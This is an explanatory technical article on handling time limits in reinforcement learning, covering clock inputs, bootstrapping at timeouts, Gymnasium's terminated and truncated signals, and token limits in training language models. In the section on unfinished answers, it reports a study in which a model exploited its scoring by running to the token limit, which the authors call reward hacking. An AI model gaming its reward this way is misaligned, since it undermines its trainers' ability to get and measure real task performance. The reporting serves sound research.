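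These figures apply to particular trained agents. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Patterson, Neumann and colleagues compare an agent to a single rat and its algorithm to a breed. Agents from the same algorithm can behave differently, as the five time-unaware drivers did. Thousands of drives with one agent would measure that agent precisely but would not show whether the missing clock caused its collisions. To find that out, the developer needs to train several agents with a clock and several without.

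Controlling a walking robot is too complex a problem to solve exactly, so a small task can test only the training method and how the developer supplies the time. The robot's own policy still needs the other tests.

### Run past the old limit

In the last test, the developer lengthens the episode and watches what the agent does when the old limit passes. Pardo and colleagues trained some of their hoppers in episodes of a few hundred steps, then let them run for up to a million steps, more than two hours of simulated time.

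A hopper that makes a final leap will fall at about the old time limit. The leap is correct if the deadline is real and a fault if the robot is supposed to keep walking. Falls spread evenly over the episode suggest poor balance instead. If an agent that supposedly has no clock keeps falling at the old limit, it probably has a hidden clue to the time.

For a time-aware agent, the developer also has to decide what the clock should show. If it counts down to the old limit and then stays at zero, the test shows whether the agent survives past its old deadline. SB3-Contrib's code normally takes the limit from the environment, so doubling the episode's length makes the countdown run half as fast. A leap that used to start 40 steps before the end will then start about 80 steps before it, and the hopper may fall well before the new deadline.

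Longer episodes can also reveal whether the training software recorded timeouts as task endings. The developer compares the agent's value estimate at the old limit with the discounted rewards it collects afterward. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* gives a bound on the rewards that a longer run still leaves out. With at most 1 point per step and a discount factor of 0.99, about 460 extra steps bring the error below 1 point.

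Suppose an agent without a clock balances a pole perfectly and trains in 300-step episodes. If the software treats timeouts as endings and the agent averages complete returns, it will estimate its future rewards at about 69 points, when they would be worth 100 if it carried on. The low estimate is a fault only if the task continues after the timeout.

Correcting how timeouts are recorded should help most when agents often reach the time limit. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) reports significant improvements for two simulated robots that often reach it, Ant and HalfCheetah, when the software stopped treating timeouts as endings.

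Lengthening the episode can also reveal differences in skill between agents. Toromanoff and colleagues note that several leading agents had almost identical scores in some Atari games because they all survived until the 30-minute limit. When that limit was removed, the average score of one of these agents, Rainbow, rose from 17% to 25% of the human world record across the games. Some games got stuck and never ended, so the team stopped any game after five minutes without a reward.

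### Match the symptom to the cause

Lack of skill is easiest to recognise when the agent has plenty of time. A driver one slot from the exit with 20 steps left should queue, whether or not it can see the clock. If a driver trained from that slot with a 20-step limit still overtakes often, the deadline is not the cause. A negotiation study of language models, covered later, also separates skill from the ability to keep track of time.

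The table assumes that the developer has already compared the agent with the best policy and found that it falls short.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Confirming test |
|---|---|---|
| Actions and values stay flat as time runs out, and the inputs contain no clue to the time | No clock | Add the remaining time, retrain several agents and check whether their behaviour now changes near the deadline |
| The input includes the time, but actions stay flat where the best action changes | The agent ignores the clock | Show plausible false readings and check that the results stay the same |
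| The task continues after the limit, but the value estimate there is far below the rewards the agent goes on to collect | The software records timeouts as task endings | Check how the training code handles truncated episodes, correct it and retrain |
| The agent fails even when it has plenty of time | Plain lack of skill | Retrain with a clock and a generous limit, and check whether the same mistakes remain |

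## Choose between showing the clock and looking past the time limit

A developer whose agent misbehaves near the time limit must first determine whether the task really ends there, because the fix for each kind of task does harm when applied to the other. If the task does end at the limit, the agent's observations should include the time left, and its value estimates should include no reward after the limit. If the limit exists only for training, the agent should learn as though the episode had continued.

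The choice depends on how people will use the agent, so it cannot be determined from the simulator. One test is whether the agent's actions still matter to anyone one step after the limit. The task has ended if they don't, as with a driver who arrives at a closed exit, but it continues if, for example, a fall would still damage the robot.

### Show the clock when the task ends at the limit

An agent with a clock learns a value for each combination of state and remaining time. After every step, one-step bootstrapping moves the old estimate towards a target. For an agent with n steps left, Pardo and colleagues define it as

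target = r, if the episode ends for any reason, including a timeout

target = r + γ · v(s′, n − 1), otherwise

Here r is the reward for the step and s′ is the next state. The second line uses the estimate for s′ with one fewer step left. An agent without a clock has only one estimate for s′, however much time is left, which is how value leaked to unreachable cells in the gridworld.

In a small task, the developer can give the agent a separate table of values for each time step, as Pardo and colleagues did in the gridworld. A 20-step version of Queue of Cars needs 20 tables with nine slots each. A neural network needs only one extra input for the time remaining. This input went from 1 at the start to 0 at the end in the 2017 workshop experiments, and from 1 to −1 in the 2018 experiments.

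If the time limit varies, the input should show the time remaining. After 14 steps, a driver has six steps left in a 20-step drive but only one in a 15-step drive, so the driver cannot decide whether to overtake from the number of steps taken alone. Gymnasium includes a tool called TimeAwareObservation, which the Farama Foundation describes as adding the current time step to the input. That is elapsed time, so a developer who varies the limit has to subtract it from the limit to get the time remaining.

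Scaling can undo this precaution. If the input is the fraction of the episode remaining, 0.1 means two steps in a 20-step drive and 100 steps in a 1,000-step one. Dividing the remaining steps by the same number in every episode, such as the longest limit the agent will meet, avoids the confusion. For physical robots, Pardo and colleagues suggest using real time instead of counting steps.

Memory is a weaker substitute for showing the clock. The agent must first learn that counting its steps is useful, and counting doesn't reveal a limit that changes from one episode to the next.

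### Learn about several deadlines from one step

In *Reinforcement Learning with Time*, Harada (1997) had already objected to simply adding time to the state. Doing so lets an ordinary algorithm solve the task, but Harada showed that the algorithm learns inefficiently because it ignores what is known about the structure of the environment.

In Queue of Cars, for instance, the developer knows that the traffic follows the same rules throughout the drive. Suppose the driver overtakes with 12 steps left and moves up a slot. An agent with one table per time step updates only its estimate for 12 steps left, although the move would have had the same chance of success with five or 18 steps left. The agent therefore has to learn the odds of overtaking separately for each number of steps left.

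Harada's alternative, Q_T-learning, considers several points in time at once. Pardo and colleagues did not adopt it because they wanted to cover tasks whose rewards or rules change over time. If the oncoming traffic grew heavier towards evening, a manoeuvre that worked at noon might not work at dusk. Using a neural network also weakens Harada's objection, since what the network learns with 12 steps left affects its estimates for 11 and 13. But this sharing is least reliable just before the deadline, when the best action can change from one step to the next.

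Pardo and colleagues call their paper perhaps the first attempt to apply the idea to the problems and practices of reinforcement learning, which understates the earlier work. Besides Harada's paper, Garçia and Ndiaye (1998), in *A Learning Rate Analysis of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Finite-Horizon*, had defined two algorithms for tasks with a fixed number of steps, including tasks whose rules change over time. They also analysed how large each update should be, and their experiments confirmed which of the two algorithms learned better.

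A later method puts one step of experience to use for every deadline. De Asis, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning*, train a separate estimate for each number of steps h, from 1 up to some maximum H. Their version of Q-learning uses

target for h steps = r + γ · (highest estimate in s′ for h − 1 steps)

and sets every estimate for zero steps to exactly 0. This is backward induction with observed steps in place of known probabilities. The one-step estimates depend only on immediate rewards, so they settle first. The two-step estimates then have something solid to build on, and so on up to H.

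In the gridworld, this removes the leak. For a cell four moves from the large goal, the three-step estimate for setting off builds on the two-step estimate for a cell three moves away. That two-step estimate is 0 because the agent can't reach the goal from there in two steps. Setting off is therefore worth −1 and staying put is worth 0, so the agent stays. A single observed move updates all three estimates, whatever the clock showed when the agent made it.

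The agent still needs a clock when it acts, because it has to know which estimate to use. With n steps left, it should take the action with the highest n-step estimate. A driver who always used the 20-step estimates would act as if 20 steps remained, even on the last step.

De Asis and colleagues were mainly interested in stability. In ordinary Q-learning, an estimate partly depends on itself, since the agent may return to the same state. This feedback can make the estimates grow without limit when the agent uses a neural network and learns from a different policy's experience. Fixed horizons remove the feedback because each estimate depends only on estimates for shorter horizons.

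The drawback is that the agent makes H updates after every step. Sutton described the basic procedure in 1988 but left it untested for this reason. De Asis and colleagues argue that modern hardware can do the updates in parallel. They also show that an agent that adds up n rewards before bootstrapping needs only about n − 1 + H/n operations per step. For a horizon of H = 900 steps and n = 30, that is 59 operations instead of 900. This saving applies only to predicting the results of a given policy. An agent that is still looking for the best policy needs the best action at every horizon, including the ones the shortcut skips.

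### Behaviour fitted to the end

Whichever method the developer chooses, a time-aware agent learns to act as if no reward can follow the deadline. The developer wants this if the deadline is real. If it isn't, the hopper's final leap makes it fall when it still has hours of walking to do. Pardo and colleagues call such a policy "not viable" for a robot that should keep moving.

The driver who starts one slot from the exit with three steps on the clock is a small example of the same problem. If the exit stays open after the clock runs out, the driver's last-step gamble is unnecessary, because continuing to queue would eventually get the car there. If the car is still in the queue when the clock reaches zero, the agent must act on a clock reading it has never acted on before, and its training does not guarantee what it will do next.

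Misplaced inaction can be just as harmful. The time-aware gridworld agent stands still when four moves from the large goal. Walking there would be worth 44.6 points at a discount factor of 0.99 if there were no real deadline.

### Look past the limit when the task goes on

Partial-episode bootstrapping leaves the clock out and changes what happens at a timeout:

target = r, if the task itself ends

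target = r + γ · v(s′), otherwise, including at a timeout

The reasoning is that the value of any state has two parts: the rewards the agent collects before the cut, and the discounted value of the state it has reached when the cut comes. Pardo and colleagues write this as

v(s) = average of [rewards before the cut + γⁿ · v(state at the cut)]

where n is the number of steps before the cut. Software that treats a timeout as the end of the task drops the second part. The loss can be large. For an agent that earns a steady reward with γ = 0.99, about 60% of the value of the starting state lies beyond a 50-step limit.

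In the gridworld, this one change made the agent head for the more rewarding goal every time. Its value estimates two, three and four moves from the large goal rose from 31.3, 19.7 and 12.0 to 47.5, 46.0 and 44.6. On a five-by-five grid, an agent beside the small goal would turn down a sure 19 points and walk seven cells to the large one, for a value of 40.3. It never makes that walk in training, because its episodes last three steps. It pieces the route together from fragments of experience, and doing the same thing misled it when the deadline was real.

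For the workshop version, Pardo and colleagues trained 40 hopper agents with each method in episodes of 200 steps, or 1.6 seconds of simulated movement, and then tested them with a limit of a million steps. The longest run by any standard agent was 7,238 steps, just under a minute. Agents that bootstrapped at timeouts reached the million-step limit seven times, which is more than two hours of simulated hopping.

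The seven occasions came from at most seven of the 40 agents. The team tested every agent once every 10,240 steps during training, so these were the best of many attempts. The experiment shows that an agent can learn to hop almost indefinitely from episodes of 1.6 seconds, but not that agents usually do.

For the 2018 version, the team lengthened the hopper's training episodes to 300 steps and added Walker2d. Partial-episode bootstrapping significantly outperformed the standard method on both. They also trained a standard agent in the usual 1,000-step episodes for comparison, and concluded that short episodes are sufficient if the agent bootstraps when they end. But they scored these tests by discounted return, which barely reflects long-term endurance. At γ = 0.99, rewards after the first 1,000 steps make up less than a hundredth of one percent of the maximum score, so a robot that falls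 at step 1,001 scores almost the same as one that hops for two hours. The step counts in the workshop version are better evidence of endurance.

Pardo and colleagues also built a task with no natural end. A ball pushes a cube across a walled floor to a target. When the cube arrives, the agent earns 1 point and the target moves. The agent gets no reward for partial progress, so it needs frequent resets to come across any targets. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually just enough for one target, and test episodes lasted 1,000.

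A standard agent gains little here by leaving the ball well placed for the next target, because the episode usually ends before the next point. In the workshop experiments, its performance got significantly worse after a while. It reached at most 21 targets in a test episode, compared with 36 for the agent that bootstrapped at timeouts. These are again best results, but the 2018 version also reports a drastic difference in the average.

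### Old timeouts in the replay buffer

The last of these experiments concerns experience replay. Zhang and Sutton found in 2017 that a badly chosen buffer size can ruin learning. Pardo and colleagues suspected that mishandled timeouts were part of the reason, and repeated one of Zhang and Sutton's tests.

The task was a gridworld with a fixed start and goal. Every step cost 1 point, later rewards counted in full, and the limit was 200 steps. The agent used tabular Q-learning and took a random action 10% of the time. The team averaged the results over 30 seeds and compared buffers that held 40, 60, 100 and a million steps.

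When the agent treated timeouts as endings, performance fell quickly as the buffer grew, just as Zhang and Sutton had found. When it bootstrapped at timeouts, it learned much faster and buffer size made almost no difference.

The reward rule may explain this. The move that reaches the goal earns −1 and ends the episode, so its target is −1. If a timeout also counts as an ending, the target for whatever move the agent made at step 200 is −1 too. A cell 30 moves from the goal, whose true value is −30, can then look as good as a cell next to the goal. Because the buffer holds a million steps, the agent keeps training on such moves long after it has stopped timing out.

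Pardo and colleagues say that showing the agent the clock should also prevent this, because the agent can then anticipate the timeout. They tested only the bootstrapping fix.

### Conditions for looking past the limit

An agent that bootstraps at a timeout relies on its own value estimate for the last state, without having seen what follows that state in the episode. If every episode starts in the same place and stops after 50 steps, the agent may have almost no experience of the states just beyond its reach. Pardo and colleagues therefore recommend starting episodes from widely varied states, so that a state at the end of one episode also appears in the middle of another.

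The same fix works whenever an episode is cut off for a reason outside the task. For example, a laboratory may stop a robot that leaves its marked area, although the job would have continued. Developers can also cut episodes short on purpose. If training starts close to the goal and gradually moves further away, the software can stop an episode as soon as the agent reaches states it has already trained on and use the existing estimate for the rest.

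If the task really does end at the limit, however, partial-episode bootstrapping trains the agent to ignore a real deadline. A driver trained this way in Queue of Cars learns to queue in every slot, because in an endless drive with γ = 1, waiting has no penalty and every attempt to overtake risks a collision. With a real limit of 15 steps, that driver reaches the exit only about half as often as a driver with a clock.

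Partial-episode bootstrapping, which looks past the time limit, loses little reward in tasks where the last few steps hardly matter, so its good scores in the *Tonic* tests may not hold in tasks where those steps matter more.

### When training stops before a real deadline

Some tasks need both repairs. Suppose the task truly ends after 1,000 steps, but the developer stops each training episode after 50 to give the agent more variety. The agent needs a clock because the deadline is real, and it also needs to look past the cut at step 50 because that one isn't. Combining the two targets gives

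target = r, if the task itself ends, including at step 1,000

target = r + γ · v(s′, n − 1), otherwise, including at the cut after step 50

| Step | What stops | Clock after the step | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Only the training episode | 950 steps left | r + γ · v(s′, 950) |
| 1,000 | The task | 0 steps left | r |

Two mistakes are easy to make here. If the clock counts down to the cut at step 50, the agent learns to make its final leap 950 steps early. If the clock is right but the software treats the cut as the end of the task, the agent learns to expect no reward after step 50. In the pole-balancing task with γ = 1, it would then value a well-balanced pole with 950 steps left at 0 instead of 950.

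Even with the right targets, the agent will not learn about the deadline if every episode begins with 1,000 steps on the clock, because it then sees only readings from 1,000 down to 950. It can work out that having 1,000 steps left is worth 50 points more than having 950 left, but its experience doesn't determine what 950 steps are worth, and it never practises the last moments.

The advice to vary the starting state therefore also applies to the clock, which is part of the state. The developer could start some episodes with 1,000 steps left, others with 950, and so on down to 50. Only the last group reaches the real deadline, and what the agent learns there spreads back to the other 19 groups. If the task changes over time, as when a robot assembles a device, the simulator also has to set up a plausible half-finished state for each starting time.

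### What Gymnasium's two signals leave to the designer

Since version 0.26, Gym's step function has returned two signals, "terminated" and "truncated", in place of the old "done". The Farama Foundation recommends that learning code use only the first of them to decide whether to bootstrap:

target = r + γ · (1 − terminated) · v(s′)

"Terminated" is 1 if the task has ended and 0 otherwise. The formula also works when both signals are on, such as when a car reaches the exit on the last allowed step.

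The Farama Foundation deliberately broke existing programs with this change. Its developers considered keeping "done" and attaching the extra information to it, but old code would then have kept running without accounting for the difference. They also considered having the environment return a discount factor that is zero when the task ends, as Google's TensorFlow Agents library does. They rejected this partly because Gym is supposed to describe tasks without favouring any method of solving them.

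Termination and truncation signals don't show whether a time limit is part of the task. Towers and colleagues describe termination as depending on the state and truncation as depending on time, and the standard code for time limits always reports a truncation. But the Farama Foundation's guide counts a limit built into the task as a termination. The two descriptions agree if the state includes the remaining time, because having no time left is then part of the state.

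This is a problem for a developer whose deadline is real. The standard code for adding a time limit to Queue of Cars reports a truncation when time runs out. Learning code that follows the recommended formula then bootstraps, as if the agent could still reach the exit. Adding the clock to the input does not help, because the agent still never learns that time runs out. The developer has to make the environment report "terminated" at the deadline and also show the agent the time.

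### Use the right next state

Looking past a timeout requires estimating the value of the state the agent has just reached. Many programs use the wrong state, because the software resets the environment as soon as an episode ends and passes the first state of the next episode to the learning code. *Bridging the Gap* (2026), which adapts SAC for legged robots, stresses that the agent must bootstrap from the state immediately before the reset. Otherwise, a robot that was falling over when time ran out gets credit for the steady pose in which the next episode begins.

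Algorithms such as PPO add a further complication because they combine estimates over many steps. To calculate how much better each action turned out than expected, they work backwards through the stored data, carrying part of each step's result to the step before. In *rl-triton*, a software library for these calculations, Zehnder (2026) sets out what should happen at each kind of boundary.

| What happened after the step | Value of the next state | Carry over results from the next stored step? |
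|---|---|---|
| The episode continued | Current estimate | Yes |
| The task ended | 0 | No |
| Something outside the task cut the episode | Estimate for the state before the reset | No |
| Data collection paused in mid-episode | Estimate for the state reached | There is no next stored step |

Programs most easily go wrong on the third row. The next entry in the data belongs to a different episode, so the code must stop the carry-over just as it does when the task ends, but it must still add the value of the state the agent reached. A program that uses the same signal for both cases can't do this.

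It also matters when the code calculates that value. PPO uses its data almost immediately and then discards it, so *Bridging the Gap* considers it acceptable to calculate the value once, during data collection. SAC may reuse a step long afterwards, once its estimates and policy have changed. The paper therefore has SAC store the state before the reset and recalculate its value each time the step is used in training.

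Bootstrapping at time limits is now routine for algorithms that reuse old data. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it "standard off-policy practice" and covers it in a few lines of an appendix.

### When timeouts pass for failures

A method that learns from complete returns cannot bootstrap at timeouts. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* instead lets its episodes run past the usual limit, until discounting makes the missing rewards negligible. Across 15 simulated robot tasks, this reduced the steps needed to reach a target score by 10.4%, counting those spent on the longer episodes. Extending episodes works only if the developer can still run the robot.

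With old recordings, that is no longer possible. In *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation*, Wang, Bowden and colleagues (2026) judge how well robot arms perform from recordings that show only whether and when the arm completed its task. A robot may drop an object, pick it up and try again until time runs out. The recording looks the same whether the robot was stuck or a second from success. Counting every timeout as a failure makes the robot seem worse than it is, an error they call truncation bias.

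To remedy this, they first give each state in the successful recordings a value from −1 at the goal to 1 for no sign of success. A state k steps before success gets 1 − 2γᵏ, so with γ = 0.99 a state ten steps away gets about −0.81. They then look for similar states in the recordings that timed out. If the robot was in a position that led to success ten steps later in a successful recording, that position and the ones leading up to it get a better value.

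On two simulated tasks and one in which people folded cloth, this method tracked progress more accurately than one-step bootstrapping or averaging complete returns, and substantially reduced the bias. But it can correct a timeout only if the recording overlaps with a successful one. If a robot was about to succeed in a way nobody had recorded, the attempt still counts as a failure. Developers of language models can instead leave cut-off answers out of training, as the next section explains.

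### A large study that found no difference

*What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, a Google study by Andrychowicz and colleagues, trained more than 250,000 agents to compare over 50 design choices, including how to handle episodes that reach the step limit. None of the agents could see the clock. The first option treated the last step like any other ending. The second left the estimate for the final state as it was and drew no conclusion about the final action, because what would have happened next was unknown.

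The tasks were five simulated robots, including the hopper and Walker2d. The researchers varied the handling of timeouts, the discount factor, and the number of times the agent repeats each action. They trained three agents for each combination and compared the results a developer could expect after moderate tuning. The discount factor mattered a great deal, but the handling of timeouts seemed to make no difference. They advise developers not to bother with it when the time limit is large.

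They attribute this to the 1,000-step limit in all five tasks. A calculation for the pole-balancing task supports their explanation. Suppose an agent without a clock never drops the pole, the software treats timeouts as endings, and the agent averages complete returns. With γ = 0.99, the correct estimate for an unlimited task is 100 points.

| Time limit | Estimate the agent learns | Share of the starting state's value beyond the limit |
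|---|---|---|
| 50 steps | 22 | 60.5% |
| 200 steps | 57 | 13.4% |
| 300 steps | 69 | 4.9% |
| 1,000 steps | 90 | less than 0.01% |

Pardo and colleagues found their large differences with limits of 50 to 300 steps, where the estimates are far too low. At 1,000 steps, the error is modest.

The design of the Google study also made a difference harder to see. Its scores averaged performance over all of training, including the early period when most of these robots fall long before the limit. The tests also measured ordinary episodes of the five tasks, so a robot earned nothing extra for being able to keep walking after step 1,000.

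The studies disagree on this, since the Google study included Ant and HalfCheetah, the two robots that improved with correct handling in *Learning to Locomote*. The correction takes only a line or two of code once the software separates the two signals, so a developer who trains with a limit of 1,000 steps has little reason to leave it out, though they shouldn't expect it to fix an agent that performs badly.

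## Language models under token and time limits

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. During training, developers limit how many tokens it can write, and users may set their own limits, such as an hour of work. A language model has an advantage over the drivers and robots because it reads back everything it has written, which gives it a record of how much it has used. But it often lacks information about the total it can use, or a reason to take that total into account.

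### Unfinished answers in training

Many developers use reinforcement learning to train models on problems whose answers software can check, such as competition maths. The model reasons in writing, sometimes for more than 10,000 tokens, and earns a reward only if its final answer is correct. If it reaches the token limit before giving a final answer, the software stops it and usually scores the attempt as a failure.

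These limits mostly serve to save computing time. The same model can later write much longer answers for its users, so the limit is usually a truncation and not part of the task. Developers of robots can bootstrap at such a cut. The language-model studies below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has no value estimates to bootstrap from. Instead, the model answers each problem several times, and GRPO compares the reward r for each answer with the rewards for the others:

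advantage = (r − average reward for the problem) / standard deviation of those rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. An unfinished answer that is scored as a failure therefore becomes less likely, even if its reasoning was sound and it was a few lines from the solution.

*DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, argues that penalising answers cut off by the token limit can give the model a misleading signal about whether its reasoning was valid. It instead leaves these answers out of the update. Adding this change to plain GRPO raised a 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 maths competition from 30% to 36%.

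The full system also includes a gradual penalty for length. Answers of up to 16,384 tokens lose nothing, and the penalty then grows linearly to a full point at the hard limit of 20,480. Adding this penalty raised accuracy from 38% to 41%. The team added its changes one after another, so each gain might have been different in another order.

### What happens when running out of tokens has no penalty

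He, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the same remedy in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* and decided against it. They began training a 7-billion-parameter model with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, and at first about 40% of its answers reached the limit.

They scored these answers as failures, and overall accuracy rose. But among the answers that the model finished, accuracy fell sharply over the first 100 training steps and then showed only a slight upward trend. The two results fit together because, for any one problem,

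overall accuracy = share of answers finished × accuracy of finished answers

For example, if the model finishes 60% of its answers and gets 70% of those right, its overall accuracy is 42%. If it then learns to write shorter answers, so that it finishes 90% but gets only 60% of those right, its overall accuracy rises to 54%.

The fall doesn't necessarily mean the model got worse at maths. As its answers became shorter, it may have started to finish harder problems that it used to leave unfinished, which would lower the average. When He and colleagues later gave the model 32,000 tokens, it was about as accurate on AIME 2024 as before training, although its average answer had shrunk from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400.

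They then compared three ways of treating unfinished answers. The table shows the advantages for a problem that the model attempts ten times, giving four correct answers, two wrong ones and four unfinished ones.

| Treatment of unfinished answers | Correct | Wrong | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored as failures | +1.22 | −0.82 | −0.82 |
| Left out of both the average and the update | +0.71 | −1.41 | 0 |
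| Counted in the average but left out of the update | +1.22 | −0.82 | 0 |

When He and colleagues left unfinished answers out of both the average and the update, the accuracy of finished answers rose, as they had hoped. But the model also hit the limit more and more often, and its overall accuracy fell. They considered this a form of reward hacking, meaning that the model exploited a flaw in its scoring.

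This may happen because a wrong answer has a large negative advantage and an unfinished one has none, so a model that is unsure does better to keep writing until the software stops it. The advantages of the finished answers also add up to zero, so finishing is not rewarded in itself. If unfinished answers still count in the average, the advantages of the finished ones have a positive total, and overall accuracy kept rising in that version of the experiment.

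None of the three treatments did better than the others once the model had 32,000 tokens to work with. He et al. therefore kept scoring unfinished answers as failures, which at least made the model more concise. When they raised the limit to 16,000 tokens, the answers immediately began to get longer and more accurate.

### Why the best treatment depends on the limit

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, ran the comparison at four successive token limits with a 7-billion-parameter model from Nvidia. Leaving out unfinished answers clearly helped at 8,000 tokens, helped less at 16,000, made almost no difference at 24,000, and did harm at 32,000.

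They attribute the benefit at 8,000 tokens to the roughly 30% of answers that initially ran over the limit and would otherwise have added misleading penalties. This can't be the whole explanation, because He and colleagues had an even larger share of unfinished answers at that limit and found no lasting benefit. The two teams started from different models and used different problems, and neither study shows which difference mattered.

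Liu and colleagues tested their models with a maximum of 32,768 tokens, which may explain the harm at 32,000 tokens. An answer that ran over 8,000 tokens in training might have succeeded in the test, but one that ran over 32,000 would have failed there too. The 32,000-token limit is therefore effectively part of the task, and it is correct to score an unfinished answer as a failure.

The final models were also tested with a maximum of 64,000 tokens. This should favour the model that had not learned to avoid the 32,000-token limit, but it still did slightly worse.

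| Test | Unfinished answers left out | Unfinished answers scored as failures |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, 32,000 tokens | 70.2% | 71.4% |
| AIME 2024, 64,000 tokens | 72.4% | 73.0% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming), 32,000 tokens | 45.1% | 48.0% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming), 64,000 tokens | 45.7% | 48.7% |

The differences on AIME are small. Liu and colleagues estimate that chance alone moves such a score by about 0.7 points, so a gap of 1.2 points between two models is weak evidence. The gap in programming is larger and does not shrink with the longer limit. One possible reason is that very long answers are often bad. *DAPO* reports that they frequently contain gibberish and repeated words. If so, penalizing them teaches the model something useful whatever limit the test sets.

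A tight limit can also help as a stage of training, even if it lowers scores at first. In the Nvidia experiments, training with an 8,000-token limit reduced accuracy on AIME 2025 from 48.4% to 44.6%. After further training with a 16,000-token limit, the same model reached 56.7%, while a model that skipped the first stage reached 51.8%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model learned to reason more compactly under the tight limit.

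### A limit on length does not teach a model to keep to a budget

These studies gave every problem in a stage the same limit. In *Engagement Process*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can learn to adjust when the limit varies. They gave each maths problem a budget of 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 or 8,000 tokens and trained three copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on the same problems.

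The prompts expressed the budget only in words. For 1,000 tokens, the prompt included "Now time is urgent, please give me an answer immediately." For 8,000, it included a statement that there was a lot of time to think.

Two of the copies earned a reward for any correct answer. The software stopped one at 8,000 tokens and the other at 16,000. The third copy also had the 8,000-token cap, but earned the reward only if its answer was correct and within the budget. Li and colleagues then tested all three on 1,000 new problems, with a maximum of 32,768 tokens. The table shows how often each copy gave a correct answer within the budget.

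| Budget | Correctness only, 16,000 cap | Correctness only, 8,000 cap | Budget rewarded, 8,000 cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 3.7% | 28.4% | 73.3% |
| 2,000 tokens | 28.0% | 55.7% | 69.1% |
| 4,000 tokens | 39.3% | 69.6% | 75.5% |
| 8,000 tokens | 66.9% | 79.5% | 78.3% |

Halving the cap made the model's answers much shorter, whatever the budget. With the 8,000-token cap and no reward for keeping to the budget, the model wrote an average of 1,892 tokens on urgent prompts and 2,413 on prompts that allowed plenty of time. It answered 78.6% of the urgent problems correctly, but usually too late.

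In the main results, the copy rewarded for meeting the budget averaged 421 tokens for the tightest budget and 1,409 for the loosest. The paper's full results give 472 and 1,124 instead. By either pair of figures, this copy adjusted its length far more than the others did, although it used only a small part of the largest budget.

All three copies received the same instructions about time. The two that ignored them had no incentive to follow them, since their rewards were the same whether or not they met the budget. Showing an agent the time left is therefore not enough to make it keep to a budget if its reward doesn't depend on doing so.

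With the most urgent prompt, keeping to the budget lowered accuracy only slightly, from 78.6% to 76.5%. At 2,000 tokens, it lowered accuracy by about eight points. The benefit disappeared at 8,000 tokens, much as a driver gains little from a clock when the deadline is far away. The results don't show that the model understands time in general, because the same four sentences were used in training and testing.

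Li and colleagues found a similar effect in a much simpler agent that uses tabular Q-learning. Before each task, the agent sees how urgent the task is and chooses one of five depths of thinking, where deeper thinking is slower but more accurate. When it trained in a simulator where thinking took no time, it learned to choose the slowest option in 93.6% of tasks, and it missed 79.0% of its deadlines once thinking took time. An agent trained with realistic thinking times missed no deadlines and succeeded almost three times as often.

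### Rewarding a model for finishing on time

A model may also spend time waiting for a program to run or a web page to load, so it cannot work out how long it has taken by counting tokens. In *Timely Machine*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore set limits in seconds and gave models a timer they could check. In their hardest test, each model had three quarters of the time it had taken on the same problem without a limit.

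Many models hardly used the timer. GPT-5.1 checked it on only 8% of the problems in two of the three test sets, and finished 34% of the problems in one of them on time. Qwen3 models reasoned for almost the same length whatever their time limit.

Ma and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B to use the timer. They first had it imitate examples of reasoning within a time limit and then compared two kinds of reinforcement learning. The table shows the share of problems finished on time in the hardest test.

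| Training | AIME (competition maths) | GPQA (graduate science) | MATH (school competition maths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30.0% | 36.0% | 48.0% |
| After imitation | 46.7% | 48.0% | 56.0% |
| Imitation, then rewards for correct answers only | 33.3% | 46.0% | 48.0% |
| Imitation, then rewards that depend on time | 53.3% | 52.0% | 56.0% |

Further training that rewarded only correct answers undid most of what the model had learned about time on AIME and all of it on MATH. Training with the time-dependent rewards preserved those gains or increased them only slightly. On AIME, the improvement from 46.7% to 53.3% corresponds to two problems out of 30.

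Finishing on time also didn't guarantee a correct answer. The trained model finished 53.3% of AIME problems on time but solved only 33.3%. DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model, also solved 33.3%, though it finished far fewer on time.

The reward included a bonus for using up the available time, provided the answer was correct and arrived before the limit. A model that answered halfway through received 71% of the bonus, and one that answered after nine tenths of the time received 99%. The bonus encourages a model to keep thinking while time remains. It would also reward a model for finding the answer early and then waiting, as some agents did in *AgentTime*, described below.

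### Negotiators who hold out too long

A model can also face a deadline that was not part of its training. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026), two copies of the same model negotiated a job contract, one as the hiring manager and the other as the candidate. They had to agree on several terms, such as salary and holidays, and neither knew how much each term was worth to the other. On its turn, an agent could make an offer, accept the last one or walk away.

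The negotiating agents had four, five or six minutes. Each message used up the time it would take to say aloud at 150 words a minute, and the agents knew this rule. In one version, they learned the time limit only at the start. In the other, every message also came with the number of seconds left.

With GPT-5.1-chat-latest, pairs that were told the limit once reached a deal in 12 of 300 negotiations, while pairs that saw a countdown reached a deal in 97 of 300. The countdown pairs' offers were no more generous, but the odds of acceptance were more than six times as high for an offer of the same value under the same limit.

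To check whether the model simply negotiated badly, Sehgal and colleagues replaced the time limit with a limit of five to nine turns. The pairs then reached a deal in at least 98% of negotiations, so they were evidently able to compromise when they could count the turns they had left.

This comparison also suggests that the agents could have met the time limits without a clock. Their timed messages averaged 93 words, or about 37 seconds of speech. Five such messages take a little over three minutes, so a pair that settled within five turns would probably have met even the four-minute limit. As in the gridworld, a fixed policy might have been good enough, but the agents did not use it.

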